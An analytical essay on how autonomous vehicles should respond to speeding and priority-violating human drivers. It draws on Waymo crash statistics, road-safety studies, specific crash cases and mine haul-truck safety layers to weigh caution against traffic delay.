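Suppose an AV is waiting to turn across the path of an oncoming car 60 metres away. The car arrives in 4.3 seconds at 50 km/h and in 3.1 seconds at 70 km/h. The AV must travel 12 metres to clear the car's path, which takes 3.5 seconds if it accelerates from rest at 2 m/s². It gets across almost a second before the slower car arrives, but it is still in the way when the faster one does. The faster driver is also less able to prevent the crash, since stopping takes 78 metres instead of 46 under the earlier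 assumptions.

The AV has to give way here, so if it assumed the car was travelling at the posted limit, it would commit the priority violation itself. AVs can avoid this mistake by measuring the car's speed. According to Waymo's *Past the limit* (2023), the company's cars detect the speed of other vehicles and prepare to yield to one that accelerates towards a red light. *Potential Safety Benefits Associated with Speed Limit Compliance* (Campolettano, Kusano and Victor, 2025), a Waymo study, reports a speed error of less than 1 mph in nine cases out of ten for oncoming vehicles within 30 metres. An error of that size at 60 metres would change the predicted arrival time by little more than a tenth of a second.

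The driver's next action matters more. If the car doing 50 km/h speeds up at 2 m/s², it covers the 60 metres in 3.5 seconds and arrives just as the AV's tail leaves its path. An AV can allow for this by waiting for larger gaps. To have one second to spare, it needs 62 metres of clear road in front of a car at 50 km/h and 87 metres in front of one at 70. If it always waits for 87 metres, it passes up gaps of 4.5 to 6.2 seconds in law-abiding traffic that would have been long enough.

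When cars arrive at random at an average rate of *q* per second and the AV needs a gap of *T* seconds, its average wait is

*W* = (e^(*qT*) − *qT* − 1) / *q*

| Oncoming traffic | Average wait for a 4.5-second gap | Average wait for a 6.2-second gap |
|---|---|---|
| 600 cars an hour | 2.2 s | 4.7 s |
| 1,200 cars an hour | 5.9 s | 14.5 s |

Anyone queuing behind the AV also waits. *Analyzing the Potential Impacts of the Speed Compliance Behavior of Autonomous Vehicles* (Borsos, Horváth and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis of turns at traffic lights in which a left-turn lane lost nearly 40% of its capacity if AVs complied strictly with traffic law. An AV avoids most of the extra waiting if it requires the longer distance only for cars that are already going fast or speeding up.

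### The arguments for matching the traffic and for holding the limit

On a freeway with a 65 mph limit, much of the traffic may be doing 75. *Waymo's Highway Launch*, from the industry newsletter Road to Autonomy, calls a robotaxi that holds 65 mph in such traffic "a rolling obstacle" that forces other drivers to overtake, change lanes and brake. Each time a driver overtakes, somebody could make a mistake. If 3,000 cars an hour pass a fixed point at 75 mph, an AV at 65 mph is overtaken 3,000 × (1 − 65/75) = 400 times an hour, or about six times a mile. If the AV also drove at 75 mph, hardly anyone would need to pass it.

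The physical argument for holding the limit is stronger than the legal one. In Waymo's example, a car that brakes hard from 30 mph stops just short of an object in the road, while one that brakes from 35 mph, with the same driver and brakes, hits it at 20.8 mph. A pedestrian hit at 40 mph has a 45% risk of serious injury, against 22% at 30 mph, according to injury models that Campolettano and colleagues cite. In a head-on crash between two cars on a 30 mph street, the risk rises from 9% if both are at the limit to 32% if both are 10 mph over. Moran (2025), in *Waymo May Finally Teach Americans the Speed Limit*, adds that people walking or cycling find a Waymo's presence "genuinely anxiety-reducing".

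Keeping to the limit adds little travel time. A mile takes 17 seconds longer at 30 mph than at 35, and ten miles of freeway take 74 seconds longer at 65 mph than at 75. An AV at the limit is much closer to the speed of surrounding traffic than the slow truck in the mine simulation, which moved at less than a fifth of normal speed.

The argument for keeping to the speed limit is strongest on city streets, which have pedestrians and cyclists and where most speeders are only a few miles an hour over the limit. Freeways have almost no pedestrians, but speed differences are larger and overtaking is more common, so the argument for matching surrounding traffic is strongest there. An operator could therefore reasonably be more confident about keeping to the limit in town than on the freeway.

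### Speed differences and crash risk

Road to Autonomy relies on David Solomon's 1964 study of main rural highways in the United States. Solomon compared ordinary traffic speeds with the speeds of about 10,000 drivers who had crashed on the same roads. The crash rate per mile was lowest at or slightly above the average speed and rose steeply at lower and higher speeds, forming a U-shaped curve. A 1968 study of interstate highways found a similar curve.

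Critics soon pointed out that many of the slow vehicles were slowing to turn or had just pulled out, so the manoeuvre, rather than a habit of driving slowly, put them at risk. When researchers in Indiana left turning vehicles out, much of the extra risk at low speed disappeared. Critics also noted that most of the speeds given for the crashed vehicles were estimates that drivers, witnesses and police made afterwards.

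Such errors can produce a U-shaped curve by themselves. Suppose traffic averages 80 km/h with a standard deviation of 10 km/h, and every driver has the same risk of crashing. If the estimates of crash speeds have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 km/h, the estimated crash speeds vary more than the traffic speeds. Drivers at 60 km/h then appear 2.7 times as likely to crash as those at 80, and drivers at 50 km/h more than nine times as likely.

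Researchers at the University of Adelaide avoided most of these problems around 2000. They reconstructed crash speeds from physical evidence, compared them with the speeds of other cars at the same places, and left out cars that had been turning or slowing. On streets with a 60 km/h limit, the risk of a crash causing injury roughly doubled with each 5 km/h above the limit, and slower cars had no increased risk. Their later study of rural roads did not find a U-shaped curve either.

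The Adelaide study is better evidence than Solomon's, and it counts against the claim that moderately slow driving is dangerous in itself. But it does not establish whether a fleet can safely keep to the limit on a freeway. It covered human drivers who happened to be slower than others, whereas a fleet could put hundreds of cars on one freeway at exactly 65 mph, possibly side by side.

Campolettano and colleagues estimated what would happen if everyone kept to the limit on surface streets in Phoenix and San Francisco. They used speeds that Waymo's cars recorded on two dry weekdays in September 2024. They measured only free-flowing, oncoming traffic, to avoid counting drivers whom the Waymo cars had slowed. Depending on the road, 33% to 49% of human drivers were speeding, and 10% to 23% were more than 5 mph over the limit.

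They then replaced the human speeds with those of Waymo's own cars and applied a formula by the Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik, in which a change of Δ km/h multiplies the rate of fatal crashes by

*λ* = e^(0.08Δ)

A reduction of 5 km/h multiplies the number of fatal crashes by 0.67, cutting them by about a third. The coefficient is 0.06 for serious injuries and 0.04 for slight ones. Campolettano and colleagues applied the formula separately to each part of the speed distribution because the fastest drivers contribute most to the deaths. They estimate that full compliance would save 82 lives a year, 30% of the deaths on these streets.

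The result cannot show whether holding the limit is safer than matching the traffic, because the calculation bases each car's risk on its own speed alone. It leaves out any danger from driving slower than nearby cars. The result also applies to a city where everyone complies. If one car in ten slowed by 10 km/h and nobody else changed speed, the same formula would give about 5.5% fewer fatal crashes, before subtracting any crashes caused by extra overtaking.

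### How AVs that keep the limit affect other traffic

On a road with one lane each way, cars behind an AV often have to match its speed. Borsos and colleagues simulated this effect on a street in Győr, Hungary, where the limit drops from 50 to 30 km/h for 75 metres in front of a kindergarten. They first measured the speeds of 80 cars in free-flowing traffic. The cars averaged 42.3 km/h in the 30 km/h stretch, and almost none kept to the limit.

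The simulation used those speeds and covered 1,100 hours of traffic, with AV shares from 0 to 100% and flows from 100 to 2,000 vehicles an hour. In light traffic, a higher AV share lowered average speeds and lengthened trips. At about 1,200 vehicles an hour, the AV share did not affect speed over the whole section, and in heavier traffic a high share raised it slightly. In the 30 km/h stretch, congestion alone brought compliance up to 60%, while AVs raised it to 100%.

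Driving the stretch at the limit takes 9 seconds, about 2.5 seconds longer than at the measured average speed. The delay seems small compared with the benefit of slower cars outside a kindergarten. But the simulated drivers' preferred speeds came from the measurements, so the simulations do not show whether real people would accept the delay or try to overtake.

A few compliant vehicles cannot change the overall speed of traffic on a road much. Campolettano and colleagues cite a Swedish study of vehicles with automatic speed limiters, which looked at the speed that 15% of drivers exceed. That speed fell when 10% of vehicles had limiters, but it came close to the speed limit only when more than 70% did. Part of the fall occurs because the figure includes the vehicles with limiters.

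Stange, Kühn and Vollrath (2020), in *Human driver reaction to L3 vehicles in mixed traffic*, put 51 drivers on a simulated motorway. In one scenario, the AV had slowed to 80 km/h by the time it reached the speed-limit sign, while the human-driven car was still travelling at 85 or 90 km/h when it was 125 metres past the sign. Participants could tell AVs from human-driven cars by how the vehicles drove, and felt as safe around AVs as around human-driven cars.

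In a 2022 simulator study by the same group, human drivers slowed as the share of AVs rose. They may have been copying the AVs, or just stuck behind them more of the time. This matters because only drivers who have changed their habits will keep to the limit when no AV is in front.

A change in the mix of vehicles on the road can easily look like a change in how people drive. In *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had 63 people drive in traffic with automated-truck shares from 20% to 80%. Participants kept longer gaps behind trucks than behind other vehicles. As the truck share rose, they went from spending 8% of their following time behind trucks to spending 48%, but their gaps behind each type of vehicle stayed the same. Their average gap across all vehicles would therefore have risen even though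 their behaviour had not changed.

Stange, now publishing as Schmidt, and Vollrath are studying whether AVs act as role models, leading people to drive more lawfully even when no AV is nearby. DFG's *Behavioral Reactions and Adaptations of Manual Drivers in Mixed Traffic* describes their project, which began in 2023 and follows drivers over a longer period.

In *Non-Compliant Behaviour of Automated Vehicles in a Mixed Traffic Environment*, Mischinger-Rodziewicz, Hofbaur and colleagues (2025) simulated AVs that could follow more closely than the legal minimum for a few seconds near a motorway on-ramp, as people often do when changing lanes. The test did not have AVs exceed the speed limit, so the results apply to speeding only by analogy. AVs made up 25% or 50% of traffic, and their normal minimum gap was 0.9, 1.35 or 1.8 seconds. With the 0.9-second minimum, for example, they could close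 to 0.6 seconds for up to three seconds.

Allowing AVs to break the rule always increased travel times on the main road, but by less than 4%. The gap they normally kept had a much larger effect. When half the vehicles were AVs, doubling that gap from 0.9 to 1.8 seconds raised travel times by 82%. An operator worried about holding up motorway traffic would gain more from shorter lawful gaps, where its brakes and sensors allow them, than from brief violations.

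### What companies and regulators do

Waymo's policy is to follow the posted limit. Sherwood News' *To speed or not to speed* reports that Waymo's cars drive slower in construction areas and may go slightly over the limit, for example to change lanes. On freeways they generally travel at up to the posted maximum, often 65 mph, according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Waymo restricted its freeway driving in May 2026 and recalled its software the next month over a problem with construction zones.

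Tesla's robotaxis, by contrast, drive 5 mph or more over the limit in several videos described by Sherwood News. Tesla supporters defend this as keeping up with traffic. The company did not respond to questions about its policy. Its supervised system for private cars had a "Max Speed Offset" setting, which let the owner choose what percentage above the limit the car could go to match traffic. In October 2025 Tesla added a faster driving profile called Mad Max. NHTSA said it was in contact with the company about the profile, and that the person behind the wheel remained responsible for obeying traffic laws.

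That answer doesn't work for a robotaxi, which has no driver to hold responsible. Koopman told Sherwood News that comparing speeding robots with speeding people is misleading, because tickets and jail do not deter a computer. A California law that took effect in July 2026 partly addresses this problem by letting police issue a notice of noncompliance to the company when its AV breaks a traffic rule.

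*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) explains that engineers can program the speed limit as a hard constraint, which rules out any plan that exceeds it, or as a penalty, which counts against speeding but can be outweighed by other factors. A penalty lets the vehicle speed briefly to avoid a crash. If engineers set the penalty too low, it can also allow routine speeding, and an outsider would have trouble telling whether they meant to allow that or only emergency speeding.

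Either method fails if the vehicle has the wrong limit. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) points out that digital maps often lack the temporary limits at roadworks. It also cites evidence that speeding is more common among people who drive with adaptive cruise control or lane-keeping assistance switched on, particularly when the system holds a speed they set earlier.

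European regulators have mostly chosen compliance with the speed limit. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping has allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h since a 2022 amendment, but the system must obey the traffic rules of the country it is in. Since July 2024, new cars in the European Union have also had to include intelligent speed assistance, which warns drivers who exceed the limit or helps them slow down, though they can override it.

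California requires AVs to obey the Vehicle Code, with an exception for safety. To rely on that exception to match 75 mph traffic where the limit is 65, a company would need to show that 75 mph is safer than 65 in that traffic, and Solomon's curve is too weak to show that. A simpler way to reduce conflict is to keep right, as state law generally requires of vehicles slower than the normal traffic. An AV holding 65 mph in the right-hand lane complies with both the speed limit and the keep-right rule, and faster drivers can pass without weaving around it.

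## What robotaxi and mine fleets have recorded

Researchers who stage a violation know what the other driver did and can repeat it. Fleets on public roads encounter many more violations, but their operators publish little except crash reports. If an AV avoids a red-light runner by slowing down, nobody files a report. The published records therefore show how often a fleet failed to avoid a crash, and readers have to infer how the AV responded from the type of crash.

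Waymo has the most useful record because, as IIHS notes, other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, which is needed to calculate how often their vehicles crash.

### Waymo's injury crashes by type

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. Waymo compares their number of crashes with an estimate of how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance on surface streets in the same cities. It bases the estimate on police crash records and mileage data, and adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The table covers crashes that injured anyone, regardless of fault.

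| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Secondary (following an earlier collision) | 55 | 23 | −59% |

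Waymo's cars had about 182 injury crashes, including the types not shown here, which is 82% fewer than the 1,023 expected of human drivers. Front-to-rear crashes made up almost half of Waymo's total but a sixth of the human total. Intersection crashes made up 8% of Waymo's total and 39% of the human total.

The intersection figures give a rough idea of how well the cars respond to drivers who violate priority. The benchmark counts vehicles, so a crash between two cars counts twice. If one driver in each two-car crash took priority unlawfully, the other driver would account for about 202 of the 404 cases. An AV that never broke a priority rule, but responded to violators no better than people do, would still have had about 202 crashes. Waymo's cars had 15 of all kinds, at least 93% fewer. Airbag deployments give a similar estimate: 12 intersection crashes against half of 241, or 90% fewer.

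This estimate assumes that Waymo's cars meet violators as often as other drivers do. It also compares them with a lower standard than the attentive-driver model in Waymo's crash reconstructions, since some of the human drivers with priority were drunk, speeding or looking at a phone. Still, the gap is too large to be explained only by AVs obeying the rules.

Waymo's peer-reviewed results are older. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. It reports 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer intersection crashes with an airbag deployment (76% to 98%). With the more miles now available, chance variation in Waymo's 15 intersection crashes gives a range of about 94% to 98% for the reduction, and the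 range for front-to-rear crashes is 36% to 58%. Neither range includes uncertainty in the human benchmark, which may be larger.

### How much the benchmark matters

The best independent check comes from IIHS, whose researchers went through the incident reports for 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes for Waymo's driverless cars in about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive reports rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco. It had 4% more in Austin, but the sample was small.

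IIHS and Waymo report nearly the same reduction in injury crashes, although their rates are very different. Auto Service World reports the IIHS rates as 0.28 per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers, a reduction of 81%. Waymo's own figures are 0.67 and 3.77, a reduction of 82%. Waymo raises the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction 74%.

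San Francisco is the most uncertain case. Waymo estimates that human drivers there have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix, and reports that its own rate is 90% lower. If the true human rate were half of Waymo's estimate, the reduction would be 80%. The IIHS figure of 35% is not directly comparable with Waymo's 90% because it covers earlier years and includes crashes without injuries.

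Empty cars also lower the injury figures, because a collision with one can injure only people outside it. Nearly half of the miles Waymo drives in California carry no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (ADS stands for automated driving system), estimated the effect from federal incident reports of driverless-car crashes serious enough to involve an airbag, a tow or a visible injury. Someone was injured in 66% of such crashes between human-driven vehicles and in 28% of those involving driverless cars. Among driverless cars with passengers, the share was 44%. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the gap.

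Waymo says that its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployments have fallen about as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence against the claim that empty cars explain most of the safety benefit. Airbag counts are a better measure than injury counts for comparing responses to violators.

Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. Suppose an AV brakes hard for a car edging out of a side street, and the driver behind swerves into the next lane and hits someone else. Waymo is right to exclude such crashes when comparing its cars with human drivers, because police databases would not list the untouched vehicle either. But this means the comparison cannot show whether cautious AVs cause them more often than people do.

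The comparison also covers only surface streets, and analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The results may not carry over to rural highways, where violators drive faster. Waymo also cannot yet compare deaths, because the average US rate would produce only about three in 271 million miles.

### Which vehicle hit the other

Crash reports show more clearly who hit whom than who broke a rule. Jang compared the types of crash that driverless cars and human drivers have, which doesn't require mileage data and so could include every US operator. In serious rear-end crashes, AVs hit the vehicle in front 0.12 times for each time another vehicle hit them from behind (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23). Among human drivers the ratio is 1, because every such crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle. The IIHS results are consistent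 with this. Per mile, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers do, and other vehicles hit them from behind 40% less often, which gives a ratio of 0.15.

Crashes in which one vehicle turned across the other's path also made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes, at 0.23 to 0.46 times their share of human drivers' crashes. This manoeuvre caused the most trouble for AVs with priority in the test-track and reconstruction studies. The lower share suggests that it causes less trouble on real streets, but the estimate relies on a language model that sorted the reports by crash type and agreed with the structured records only 74% of the time. A cruder count without the model gave ratios of 0.57 to 0.76 in most versions, but a ratio above 1 when Jang reweighted the human crashes to match AVs' driving conditions.

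In crashes between vehicles crossing straight through an intersection, 20% of AVs were stationary at impact, compared with 0.4% of human-driven vehicles in the same position. When one vehicle turned into the other's path, the figures were 42% and 5%. Some of these AVs had probably braked to a stop for a violator that still hit them, while others may have already been waiting. The reports do not distinguish between these cases, so it is unclear how often stopping early failed to prevent a collision.

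Counts of violations are scarcer. The journalist Timothy B. Lee reviewed Waymo's 23 most serious crashes in 2024. In 16, another vehicle rear-ended the Waymo, and in three, another driver ran a red light and hit it. If that mix were typical, red-light running would account for about one in eight serious crashes, far fewer than following too closely or not paying attention.

Such reviews depend on descriptions that the operators write themselves. Jang found 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the AV had struck the other vehicle. A language model that read only the operators' descriptions identified the AV as the striking vehicle in just seven of them, even though it was told to rely on the points of contact. A human reader could make the same mistake. In 46% of the crashes for which operators named a police agency in the form, the description did not mention the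 police or give any other sign that the crash was serious enough to report. Waymo publishes no data on fault because it considers fault a legal question.

Police records also have gaps. Focal News' *Nearly Half of Police-Reported Waymo Crashes in Metro Phoenix Were Hit-and-Runs* (2026) counts 43 hit-and-runs among 88 crashes over four years. Drivers may flee because they were at fault, or because they see nobody in the other car to talk to. Either way, investigators lack the fleeing driver's account, and the best remaining evidence is the operator's own sensor recording.

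### A red-light runner and a speeding SUV

Two crashes show how much an AV's response can matter. The first happened in San Francisco late on the evening of 3 November 2023, where Folsom Street meets 11th Street. Waymo reported to NHTSA that one of its driverless cars and another car were side by side in the intersection on a green light when a third car ran the red light and hit both. The third car then hit two pedestrians on the sidewalk, one of whom had major injuries. ABC7 News reported that highway patrol officers had chased that car from the Bay Bridge and that the Waymo's passengers were unhurt.

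The published accounts give no speeds, but the Waymo may have had little time to react. Suppose the fleeing car was doing 60 mph and the Waymo 25 mph, and the corner of a building stood 10 metres from each car's path. The fleeing car would have come into view of the Waymo's sensors 1.3 seconds before impact. If the Waymo took half a second to respond and then braked at 6 m/s², it would have slowed to about 15 mph and travelled 2 metres less than without braking. That could have changed where and how hard the cars hit, but it probably would not have prevented the collision.

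Only an earlier warning would have given the Waymo a good chance of avoiding the crash. If the police were close behind with sirens on, an AV that heard them could have waited at the line despite its green light. Other AVs along the route could have reported a car driving at extreme speed, and a fleet coordinator could have held or rerouted the AVs ahead of it. A human driver in the next lane had the same green light and did not avoid the crash either. If the Waymo had stayed back, the fleeing car might still have hit that driver and the pedestrians.

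The second crash happened on 16 November 2026, on Van Buren Street in Phoenix. Two Waymos had stopped at an intersection when an oncoming SUV hit one of them, according to 12News's description of surveillance video. The impact pushed that Waymo into the other one, in the next lane, and into the vehicle behind it. *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) reports that one person had life-threatening injuries. Arizona's Family identifies that person as the SUV's driver and reports that one person from a Waymo went to hospital with lesser injuries. Police suspected speeding but had no estimate of the SUV's speed.

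The Waymo had already stopped, so it could not have slowed down or given way. It also had almost nowhere to go, with a vehicle behind it, another Waymo beside it and the intersection ahead. If the SUV was doing 25 m/s (56 mph) and was 50 metres away when its path became clear, the Waymo had two seconds to move. With a half-second response and acceleration of 3 m/s², it could have travelled 3.4 metres in that time, less than its own length.

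A similar crash happened in Scottsdale, Arizona, in June 2026. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, an AV was waiting at a red light in a left-turn lane at 2:53 a.m. when a fast SUV came from behind, crossed two lanes and hit the AV's right rear corner. The SUV's driver was seriously injured. The AV might have had some room to move, but pulling forward through a red light to escape a car that may still swerve is risky. Better responses by AVs can do little about crashes of this kind, so even an excellent fleet will have some. Speed enforcement, or speed limiters in human-driven cars, would do more.

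### Rear-end crashes and blocked roads

A fleet that brakes readily for possible violators is likely to be rear-ended more often. The records don't clearly show that this happens to Waymo's cars more often than to human-driven cars, but Waymo's safety benefit is smaller for these crashes than for other types.

In the human benchmark's 169 front-to-rear injury crashes, the driver would be in the front vehicle about half the time, or in about 85 crashes. If Jang's ratio of 0.12 applies to Waymo's 88 crashes, the AV was the front vehicle in about 78 and the rear vehicle in about 10. On this estimate, nearly all of the reduction comes from AVs running into others less often, while other drivers ran into AVs only 8% less often than into human drivers. The airbag figures suggest about 30 crashes in which another driver ran into an AV from behind, compared with 28 or 29 expected.

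The IIHS finding that other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often is more direct evidence because the researchers classified individual crashes, but it covers fewer miles and includes milder collisions. The estimate from the newer data applies a ratio for all operators to one company, and chance alone could move it by about a fifth in either direction. An operator could settle the question by publishing how hard its AV was braking, and why, in each rear-end crash.

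*Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025) gives a partial breakdown of 322 AV crashes. In 33% of them, a vehicle hit a stopped vehicle in front, and in 11% it hit one that was slowing down. Hard braking can more easily explain the crashes with slowing vehicles, since some of the stopped vehicles had been waiting at a light for some time. But others may have been AVs that had just stopped for no good reason, and telling the two apart would require data from the seconds before the crash.

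Caution can also block a road without causing a crash. On 20 December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at intersections and held up traffic. Waymo said that its cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and that the outage produced a surge of these requests. Many cars running the same software hesitated at once, causing a citywide failure of liveness, whereas a few hesitant human drivers would have caused only local delays.

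Waymo's safety statistics include crashes in which someone hits an AV that has stopped in the road, but not the time lost by people held up behind it. The robotaxi record therefore covers only the safety half of the trade-off between safety and delay, while the mine simulation measured both.

### After Waymo's cars became more assertive

Waymo has tried to reduce these delays. In 2025 Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at the company, told *The Wall Street Journal* that it had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in San Francisco because traffic there gets so busy. A car that waits for everyone at a crowded intersection may never get its turn, and it holds up the cars behind it.

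Waymo's rate of crashes with an airbag deployment hardly changed, though it should have risen if the new style were much more dangerous. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* reports 13 such crashes in 44 million miles in Phoenix and San Francisco up to December 2024, or 0.30 per million miles. The rates that Waymo published for the same two areas in 2026 imply about 41 more in the next 130 million miles, or 0.31 per million miles.

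The most recent figures look slightly better. The table compares Waymo's injury crashes up to March 2026 with those in the next three months. The three-month figures are the difference between two successive sets of published totals.

| | To March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Miles without a driver | 220.6 million | 50.7 million |
| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.71 | about 0.5 |
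| Front-to-rear injury crashes | 73 (0.33 per million miles) | 15 (0.30 per million miles) |
| Injury crashes at intersections | 13 (0.06 per million miles) | 2 (0.04 per million miles) |

These figures make a large increase in danger unlikely, but they don't separate the effect of assertiveness from that of other changes. Waymo changed its software in many ways during this period and moved into new areas. Better detection of violators could have prevented as many crashes as bolder driving caused. The three-month counts are also small, especially the two crashes at intersections.

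Evidence on traffic violations is weaker still. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. The Austin school district had counted 19 cases that school year. The violations were serious, but no public evidence links them to the change in driving style. Police in California could not issue notices of noncompliance until July 2026, which was too late for a before-and-after comparison.

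A fair test would run the cautious and the assertive software in the same city during the same weeks, with cars assigned to each at random. No operator has published such a test. It would take too long if it measured only crashes. At the current rate of 0.32 front-to-rear injury crashes per million miles, reliably detecting a 20% increase would take about 1.3 billion miles with each version. At its spring 2026 pace, Waymo would need more than six years to drive that far with just one version.

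Counting near misses would give an answer much sooner. If violators force an AV to brake hard once in 10,000 miles, the same test would need about four million miles with each version, or less than a month of driving for the whole fleet. A change in hard braking would show whether other drivers had become more or less likely to take the AVs' priority, though an increase would not prove that crashes would increase by the same amount. Waymo's cars already record the data needed for this comparison, including how close each violator came.

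### Autonomous trucks and staffed vehicles in mines

Surface mine operators can control encounters between autonomous and human-driven vehicles far more tightly than robotaxi companies can. Iron ore mines in Western Australia run large fleets of autonomous haul trucks on roads shared with water carts, graders and pickup trucks driven by people. Such mines usually have four layers of protection.

1. Barriers and entry rules keep out any vehicle that does not carry the site's tracking equipment.
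2. Satellite positioning and radio tell the control system where each staffed vehicle is, and the system draws a safety zone around it.
3. The control system grants each autonomous truck a stretch of road ahead. If that stretch would overlap a staffed vehicle's zone, the truck slows or stops.
4. Each truck has its own obstacle sensors, and people on the site can use an emergency stop if the other layers fail.

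The third layer works much like the Örebro coordinator, which gives every vehicle a point it may not pass. Site rules commonly require small vehicles to give way to haul trucks, but an autonomous truck should stop even for a driver who ignores the rule. The main difference between a mine and a city is that an unknown driver should never appear in a mine. The control system detects a violation by a tracked vehicle as soon as the vehicle's position updates, even if rock hides the vehicle from the truck.

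The protection can still fail when no driver breaks a rule. In August 2014 an autonomous haul truck at BHP's Jimblebar mine turned across the path of an oncoming staffed water cart, and the two collided. The state's mines regulator found that the water cart's driver had not been fully aware of the truck's intended path. It also faulted how the mine managed changes to the roads in its control system.

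At Jimblebar the human driver did not know what the autonomous truck would do, which is the reverse of the usual problem in mixed traffic, where the AV does not know what the person will do. Priority reassignment and early stops both depend on the fleet recognising a conflict, and neither helps if the fleet itself creates the conflict by making a turn nobody expects. Based on the regulator's findings, a mine should check every change to its digital road map against the real road before trucks use the new map, and drivers of staffed vehicles should be able to see where nearby trucks are about to go.

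An investigation of one crash explains it in detail but doesn't show how often violations occur. As with robotaxis, calculating that rate would require counts of encounters and violations, including those in which a truck stopped in time.

Mines are still well suited to comparing responses, because the same trucks meet the same staffed vehicles at the same intersections every day. A mine could use early stops on some shifts and priority reassignment on others, applying either rule only when the truck has ample room to stop. The speeds and braking rates in the Örebro simulation imply that the average delay per encounter would differ by roughly 8 seconds between the two rules. If the delay had a standard deviation of 20 seconds, about 100 encounters under each rule would be enough to detect that difference. Because the test measures delay rather than collisions, a busy site might collect enough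 data within weeks.
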